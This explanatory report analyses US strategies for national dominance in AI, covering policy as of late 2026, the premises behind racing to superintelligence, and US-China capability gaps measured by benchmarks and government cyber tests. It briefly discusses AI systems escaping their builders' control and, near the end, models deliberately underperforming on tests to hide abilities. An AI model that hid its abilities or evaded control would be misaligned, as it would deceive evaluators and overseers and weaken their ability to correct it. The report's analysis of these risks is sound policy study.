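# National Dominance in AI: The Premises, the Evidence and What to Do If They Fail

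## What national dominance in AI means

A national dominance strategy in artificial intelligence (AI) is a plan for one state to gain and keep control over frontier AI development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The state would reach the most powerful systems before any rival, then use that position to decide who else may build them and on what terms. Most of the literature concerns the United States and treats China as the rival. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

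Some documents also use the word "dominance" when the goal is only to stay ahead. The goal affects how to interpret the evidence. If China is six months behind but can still build whatever it wants, a plan for control has failed, but a plan for leadership may be going well.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as able as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls superintelligence hypothetical. He reports that many leaders of frontier companies expect model performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to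 five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

American government documents now use the term "Super Intelligence", which is easily confused with the one-word "superintelligence" of the research literature but means something different. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), that meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which includes spam filters.

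Building a frontier system takes compute, the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system, and anyone who copies the weights can run the system. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. A rival without the weights can still try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. Governments that want to slow a rival mostly use export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or other technology abroad.

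A lead is the distance between one country's best AI and another's, usually measured in months. A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as a level of technological and other advantages great enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Katzke and Futerman use a narrower notion, a decisive military advantage over states without superintelligence, which they say has two conditions. Military capability would have to improve suddenly, because rivals can match gradual improvement with their own programmes. The new systems would also have to undermine a nuclear power's second strike, its ability to retaliate after an enemy attacks first. Those who expect a sudden improvement usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research into better AI. Without an intelligence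 explosion or something like it, a state could hold a lead for years and never come near a decisive advantage.

### Four aims that resemble dominance

A state that wants general technological leadership wants its science, industry and armed forces to stay ahead. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman called this the dominant view in US politics, and they stressed that it need not include a race to superintelligence. Segal argues for this kind of leadership, saying that policymakers should build strong relationships with the AI companies and keep regulation friendly to innovation. That programme does not require the United States to stop others from building AI. It might even succeed if the United States does not build the first AGI, since Katzke and Futerman raise the possibility that a state could draw its advantage from spreading AGI through its economy rather than from leading its development.

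Dominance can mean winning customers in export markets. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models that treats the contest in much the same way. The chairmen compare the models to the cheap network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small rural carriers bought because it worked and which then cost billions of dollars to remove. Their report describes China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence, and its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative".

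On chips, this aim conflicts directly with dominance. Sacks would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own, whereas a state determined to control its rival's development would withhold them. The two aims can still align later, because a supplier can threaten to cut off customers who depend on it. Segal notes that AI companies could do this to weaker states in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

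In a defensive race, the aim is not to come second. "The risk of not being first is high," said Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, in an interview reported in the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Katzke and Futerman find the same motive among those who want the United States to race to superintelligence. These advocates fear what an adversary would do with a decisive advantage, and they do not present the race as a bid for expansion.

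A purely defensive racer should be willing to sign a treaty against building superintelligence if it could be verified, while a dominance strategist should refuse. Suppose that verification, meaning technical or human checks that a state is keeping to an agreement, could assure Washington that nobody was building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think that rational states would sign, because each prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it believes that the others will. A dominance strategist would be giving up the control it wanted to gain by racing. Few advocates have had to say publicly whether they would accept such a treaty. The two positions may look identical to Beijing anyway, because a system that neutralizes China's arsenal does so whatever its builders intended.

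Whether one country or a coalition of allies holds the lead is a separate question from how they use it. Allies who pool chips and research and leave outsiders alone share a lead. If they ration the technology to everyone else, they exercise dominance jointly, and the smaller members then have to ask how much say they would have over the strongest one.

### Who has proposed what

Two essays from 2024 come closest to a plan for control. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he wrote that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake".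 His stated motive is defensive, but if he is right about what the technology can do, the position he wants the free world to hold is a dominant one.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would scale up quickly and restrict its rivals' access to key chips. As Transformer describes the plan, authoritarian countries could convert to liberal democracy and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. This is the clearer of the two plans for control over others because it includes a method (chips and conditional benefits) and aims to change other countries' political systems, but it is a plan for a bloc of democracies, not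 for the United States alone.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China, proposed something narrower in its 2024 report. It recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation called for reaching AGI first but included no plan for governing what other countries build.

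Official policy has not fit neatly into any of these definitions. From October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, key officials also adopted the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. The policy that followed was a way to control one rival's AI development through one input, advanced chips.

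Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 then made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and his AI Action Plan of that July opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer finds, however, that the plan pursues dominance through the wide adoption of American technology. Its measures include removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Department of Defense. By the definitions above, this is general leadership plus exports. Some of the officials behind the plan did not believe in the finish line that Aschenbrenner described. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

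Transformer alleges that technology companies promoted the story of a race with China because it brought them government contracts, looser regulation and investment. It cites an official who judged that OpenAI's 2017 warning of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was a sales pitch. The companies' interest in the story does not make it false, and Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

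### The official American position in late 2026

On the day he renamed the technology, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies. Arnold & Porter describe the accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The accord concerns how companies police themselves, and Trump stated the international aim separately, at a meeting with industry executives that day: "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

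Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton. Its job is to coordinate federal agencies' work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI, according to Trump's post, which the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Sacks takes part from outside.

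The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. If the count starts from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027, though the White House can extend the work or hand it to an agency. Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter tells the Force to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, suggest ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, and leave industry primarily responsible for managing risk. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) adds that the Force will not be a research laboratory. Its role as a reviewing body is very different from the crash programme that the Commission wanted in 2024.

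Other departments have followed with their own structures and slogans. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, partly to protect American leadership against misuse of the technology by foreign states and criminals, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The most ambitious language came from the Pentagon, which renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, described the office's mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain". But The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) notes that the office's existing programmes continue uninterrupted, so the phrase is weak evidence of a new strategy.

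The US government has shown little interest in rules that would bind every country. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. A state that intended to govern AI development worldwide would need tools to do it, and export controls are the main one the United States has.

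In November the Commerce Department tightened those controls with a rule against the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres, and with licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diverting chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, also concentrates on chips and Chinese models. One chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's own bid to control every layer of the technology, from chips to weights. The report's 30 recommendations include security assessments for sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models and a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. Radio Free Asia's partial summary of the recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no new call for a Manhattan Project.

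The United States has not settled how far it will go to hold China back in AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) traces this to disagreement over what will happen when AI systems build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many China hawks expect this to give the frontrunner a decisive lead. They want much tighter controls, in part because they think the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November, and others in the industry expect another step in ordinary progress and want to keep China dependent on American compute. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of White House advisers will keep the administration from committing fully to either.

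## The argument for dominance, premise by premise

The full argument for a national dominance strategy has seven premises. The first six have to be true for the strategy to succeed, and the seventh has to be true for it to be worth attempting. In their strongest forms, with the United States as the leader, they are:

1. Lead: The United States has the best AI, or soon will. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, agree that the country and its allies are uniquely placed to build superintelligence, though they think China may be able to compete.
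2. Protection: The leader can keep its chips, model weights and methods from rivals. It does not need perfect secrecy, as long as copying a system takes a rival longer than the leader needs to build the next one.
3. Widening: A small lead grows into a large one, most obviously through an intelligence explosion that the leader enters first.
4. Decisive power: A wide lead lets its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the usual reasoning: AGI automates most labour, many AI systems working together speed up economic and technological progress, and that superiority turns into military superiority.
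5. Non-interference: Other states do not stop the leader by sabotage, cyberattack or war before it has its advantage. An advocate can argue that American nuclear forces would deter an attack on American data centres.
6. Control: The leader keeps control of its AI systems, and its institutions keep control of the people who run them. Some advocates add that a lead helps with this, because the leader can spend part of it on safety.
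7. Rivalry: If the leader held back, a rival would take the same prize and do serious harm with it.

The rivalry premise concerns whether the strategy is needed rather than whether it would work. If the first six premises hold but no rival would ever have built such a system, the strategy would work, but the leader would have accepted its burdens and dangers to prevent something that was not going to happen. If a rival is close but one of the other premises fails, the leader needs a response and this strategy does not provide it.

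The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, relied on the rivalry premise when it argued against a moratorium on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the institute cited an announcement by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Wu's announcement is good evidence of one company's ambition, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government would seek a decisive advantage if the United States did not.

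### Published versions of the argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that a state should race to AGI. The first is that AGI will soon be technically feasible. The second is that a state gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its competitors do not. The third is that national security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor is racing or is likely to.

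Katzke and Futerman assume only that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a US national project that races to build advanced AI and control AI development worldwide, and they list seven ways it could fail. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

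| Premise | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: assumptions | Katzke and Futerman: assumptions | Barnett and Scher: failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | None | None | Insufficient US lead |
| Protection | None | None | Proliferation of dangerous capabilities |
| Widening | AGI is feasible soon | Sudden progress, as a condition of decisive military advantage | Hardware or software limits |
| Decisive power | Sole control of AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage | Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage | Failure to develop a decisive strategic advantage |
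| Non-interference | None | None | War, including sabotage |
| Control | Implied by "successfully controlling AGI" | None | Misalignment; governance failure |
| Rivalry | Security depends on who wins; another actor is racing or likely to | States are rational, informed and put survival first | None |

The gaps in the table reflect the three works' different purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, reconstruct the reasons for racing, so their lists of assumptions do not address whether the racer has a lead, can protect it or can expect rivals not to interfere. They raise those points later as objections. Barnett and Scher ask whether the project would work, so their list omits rivalry.

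The match is inexact in places. Barnett and Scher's examples of proliferation involve terrorists and rogue states, while the protection premise is mainly about a rival great power. The hardware and software limits they describe include a shortage of compute, weak returns from automated AI research and a failure of current methods to reach human-level intelligence. Any of these could stop a lead from widening.

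Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, draws a distinction that the other three leave implicit. AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage may be possible in principle, but it is a much stronger claim that the United States can build it in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. The strategy depends on the stronger claim. Mateusz also separates the claim that American hegemony would be good for the United States from the claim that racing is the best way to secure American values once rivals have reacted. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

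All four versions come from critics of racing, who may attribute more to the argument than some advocates need. The clearest example is the decisive power premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a contest as AGI racing only if the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, because a race needs a finish line and "there is no GDP race". A government needs this premise if it wants to decide what China may build, but not if it only wants a stronger economy and military.

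### How the premises work against each other

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that advocates of racing already hold, and ask what else follows from them. They conclude that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous.

The danger of war follows from decisive power. If an American system could remove China's ability to retaliate, a well-informed Chinese government would see the project as a threat to its survival and would have reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman grant that full-scale American retaliation would be just as bad for China, but they think its government might still gamble on a limited attack with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

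They see only three conditions under which the United States could race without a significant risk of such a war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but they consider this unlikely because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Finally, China might believe that it could win, but that would require a very close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

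China can keep pace if it can steal American research. Better security could prevent that theft, but China would then have a stronger reason to use force. Measures that support the protection premise can therefore weaken the non-interference premise.

The control premise has a similar problem. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the state that built it, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman argue that seeking such a decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely. An advantage over every rival's forces and AI systems would probably require extremely rapid progress, leaving little time to develop new control methods when the old ones stopped working. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup more likely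 to succeed.

This critique is strongest against the position in Aschenbrenner's essay, which combines complete dominance with a close race against a capable rival. It is much weaker against people in the chip industry and the White House who expect ordinary technological progress, because they do not accept the premise about decisive power. Katzke and Futerman also assume without argument that superintelligence would give such power, so their critique is not evidence for that premise.

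An advocate of dominance can argue that the leader might pull away over many years rather than suddenly, with no single moment at which a rival has to choose between attack and submission. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see early how the race was going to end and could intervene long before it did. They add that gradual gains would spread across borders, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies, so the leader would never get far enough ahead to dominate.

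The second reply is stronger, because the first assumes that governments will risk war over a distant forecast, which they have often declined to do. As Mateusz notes, the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s.

Denying suddenness also creates a problem for the advocate, who then needs another reason to expect the lead to widen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require a very large gap. They picture AI development as a series of numbered capability levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one just behind it. If progress is gradual, the leader has to stay ahead through many levels while the rival steals, copies and builds. The argument then depends far more on the protection premise than it would in a short race.

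A defender of dominance can also accept the dangers and argue that holding back is worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this argument. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. A government that puts its own survival first will go ahead, because a 10% risk is smaller than a 20% risk. But the 10% covers only loss of control. If war or a coup added another ten percentage points, the two risks would be equal, and a reliable agreement that neither side will build could reduce both. The critique shows that racing is dangerous, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the rival would do and what agreements are available.

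Advocates can also dispute the link between speed and loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument that safety research advances mainly alongside frontier AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and can use them as assistants. If so, a slower race would slow safety research as well. They reply that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one.

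*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that some advocates cite the danger of superintelligence as a reason to race, because a rival that lacks caution might fail to align its system (make it act as its developers intend). That argument depends on evidence that the leader would be more careful than the rival, and racing gives the leader less time to be careful.

### Multiplying the premises

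A plan that depends on six likely premises can still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose each premise needed for success has an 80% chance of being true, and that the premises are independent, so the truth of one has no effect on the others. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%. For the strategy to have even odds, each premise would need a probability of about 89%. One weak premise sharply lowers the chance of success. If five premises are at 90% and one is at 30%, the chance is about 18%. The calculation leaves out rivalry because it affects whether the strategy is worth trying, not whether it would work.

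These figures show how a chain of premises behaves. They are not estimates of the strategy's chances, and they can mislead in several ways.

The estimated probability that the whole argument holds depends on how finely someone divides it. If each premise has a probability of 80%, multiplying them gives 64% for two premises, 41% for four and 21% for seven. A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting its premises and giving each piece the same probability as the original premise.

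The premises are also correlated. If each of the six has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true could be from 40% to 90%, depending on how they are correlated. It is 90% if they all fail in the same cases, and 40% if no two ever fail together, because the six 10% risks then add up to 60%. If each premise has an 80% chance, the range is zero to 80%.

Some premises are probably correlated. An intelligence explosion would make both a widening lead and decisive power more likely. If those two premises were always both true or both false, six premises at 80% each would be equivalent to five, and the chance of success would rise from 26% to 33%.

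Some other premises become less likely when others come true, as the internal critique shows. Suppose lead, protection, widening and decisive power each have an independent 90% chance, so the chance of all four is 66%. Suppose also that success on all four alarms rivals and speeds up development so much that non-interference and control each fall to 50%. The strategy's chance of success is then about 16%, far below the 53% from simple multiplication. A sound estimate would use the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones have come true.

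Multiplication also counts anything short of complete success as failure. Mateusz considers the case where the United States gains a large but not decisive advantage. It might be sure of eventually winning a war against China and its partners, but only with sizable losses. It might have a stronger position in negotiations but still have to compromise. A government that wanted general leadership, or only to avoid coming second, might be satisfied with such an advantage.

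The same result could leave a government that wanted control worse off than if it had never raced. Mateusz expects that the United States would have only a short time to use its advantage before China caught up, and would probably be unwilling to take the aggressive steps needed to preserve it. If neither side gained a clear advantage, the result could resemble the Cold War, with proxy wars and a risk of escalation.

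Failures differ just as much. If China overtakes the United States early on, the project has wasted money and time, but the losses are far greater if the project starts a nuclear war or produces a system that nobody can control. A government therefore learns little from a 26% chance of success unless it also knows how the other 74% divides among these failures.

### Assumption-Based Planning

A government has to act before it knows whether all its premises are true. RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US armed forces, developed a method called Assumption-Based Planning for this problem. The US Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending existing trends, an approach that became unreliable as the Cold War ended. With RAND's method, planners start from an existing plan and look for ways it could go wrong.

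*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. Planners begin by listing the important assumptions, those whose failure would require significant changes to the plan. Dewar's later book of the same name calls these "load-bearing assumptions" instead.

Planners then ask which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the period that the plan covers. For assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is weakening. They also choose two kinds of action. Shaping actions are meant to influence whether the assumption holds, usually by protecting it. Hedging actions prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. In Dewar's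 example, a dinner plan depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car in for repair is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

RAND's work for the Army shows how the method separates load-bearing assumptions from others. One Army concept assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would have been in serious trouble if they were not. The concept also assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies, but Dewar and colleagues did not class that assumption as important because the Army could follow the same plan alone.

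In a 1987 case closer to the AI debate, Dewar's team found that a proposed doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption later became more secure, but the finding led to changes in the doctrine that dealt with the lead explicitly.

The evidence for the method is modest. Dewar and colleagues judged it mainly by whether planners found it useful, and they conceded that no short-term test could prove its value. They also found that it worked better on mature plans, because a tentative plan reveals fewer of the trade-offs that expose its assumptions. This makes the method harder to apply to AI dominance. Mateusz finds that most advocates stop at the advice to reach powerful AI first and do not discuss how the United States would use its advantage, so anyone applying the method has to supply some of the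 plan as well as its assumptions.

The aim determines which of the seven premises the argument needs. For example, only a plan of control needs the premise of decisive power. How vulnerable a premise is depends on the period considered, since a lead that looks safe for two years may be very doubtful over ten.

For the protection premise, a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a rival state would be a signpost. Stronger security at AI companies would be a shaping action. Preparing defences on the assumption that the rival already has the model would be a hedging action, and it would be useful even if nobody detected the theft.

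Dewar and colleagues stress that a signpost must be unambiguous and that an adversary should not be able to fake it. This is hard for the lead premise. The obvious signpost is a comparison of American and Chinese models on the same tests, but Barnett and Scher warn that developers might deliberately make their models underperform.

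## Whether one country is ahead, and by how much

Of the seven premises, the lead is the easiest to check, because outsiders can run the same tests on American and Chinese models. It is fairly clear that the United States is ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

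The current size of the lead is harder to establish. Estimates from 2026 range from near parity to a lead of about nine months. Some analysts compare today's test scores, some count the months China needs to match an American result, and others add up chips, money and users.

### Test scores

The best-known figure for the gap between the top American and Chinese models, 2.7%, comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The figure is based only on the Arena leaderboard, where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, 39 more than the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, was smaller, at 22 points.

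The percentage means little, because these ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, voters' preferences would be the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The 39-point gap is more informative, because on the usual chess scale it means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, and it reflects which answers people like rather than which model can finish a difficult task.

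Stanford HAI also writes that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025. It says DeepSeek's R1 matched the best American model in February 2025, but its own scores for that month put R1 five points behind OpenAI's o1.

Two comparisons from the autumn of 2026 produced very different results. One was a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis published on 5 October and covered in the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It found that the best Chinese models were 3% behind the best US models on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

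Less than eight weeks later, the gap on another broad index was much wider. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, or 28% less. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did worse, so its index is an unreliable measure of how much the gap had changed.

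The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the test is, because a test cannot show how far apart they are when both solve nearly everything. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On high-school mathematics competition problems, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

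### Months behind

A lag in months shows how long ago American models reached the best Chinese model's current level. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, appeared. At that rate, a 5-point gap is a lag of roughly four months (5 ÷ 14 × 12). Models without such reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be a lag of ten months.

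New models arrive at irregular intervals and rarely match an older one exactly, so analysts have to choose what to compare. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap and prefers the third: count from the nearest frontier model above the trailing model, count from the nearest one below it, or compare smooth trend lines fitted to both groups.

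Choosing a different US model for comparison can change the estimated gap by months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In data from Epoch AI, it scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models show the same problem. It first estimated that the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, the average was four months. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favors open-weight models, because one that is still behind can count as having caught up when the estimates are uncertain.

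When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. The same scores therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months depending on the method, so the increase from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is widening.

### Open-weight lag and national lag

An open-weight lag compares models by how developers release them, not by country, and American companies release open-weight models too. According to Stanford HAI, Meta's Llama 3.1 helped narrow the open-weight gap on Arena to seven points in August 2024. This narrowing was not evidence of Chinese progress. American open-weight models may help explain why Epoch AI's average lag was three months for open-weight models but seven months for Chinese models over much the same years.

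Chinese companies also keep some models closed. In March 2026, the best Chinese model on Arena scored ten points higher than GLM-5, the best open-weight model from any country. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest weights, the lag of open-weight models would grow even if China kept pace.

The open-weight lag is more useful for judging how soon a dangerous ability will be available to everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats it as the time cyber defenders have to prepare, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

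### Government tests

CAISI assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that a model's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Each model's fitted ability is its overall score.

CAISI (2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

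GLM-5.2 came closer in June. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

British testers reached the same result on short cyber tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reported that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on those tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Across both kinds of test, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models the institute tested in 2025.

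UK AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI used different tests, so the two figures do not show that the gap has grown again.

The newest US government test evaluated Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that the American lead might have disappeared. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena and cost 40% less, but Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June.

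The following week, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a clear gap between Kimi K3 and the most capable American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks attacking browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The assessment covers only cyber ability and does not estimate the lag in months.

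Governments can publish such tests quickly, but they often have not. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

### What the tests can miss

Developers can tune a model for well-known tests. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones, and found a lag of eight months. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before it saw the scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also compared public with private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor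 of two.

Private tests, by contrast, can underestimate Chinese models. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured model scores lower than it should. CAISI reduced this risk by running the models on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published results. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

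The tests contain errors. Stanford HAI cites a review that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42% across nine common benchmarks. It also cites research suggesting that a model's high Arena rank partly reflects adaptation to Arena.

Barnett and Scher's warning about deliberate underperformance applies to both countries. A Chinese company might hide a model's abilities so that export controls are not tightened, and an American company might do so to avoid regulation. Hiding abilities is probably easier with a closed model, because testers who have an open model's weights can retrain it to bring out hidden skills.

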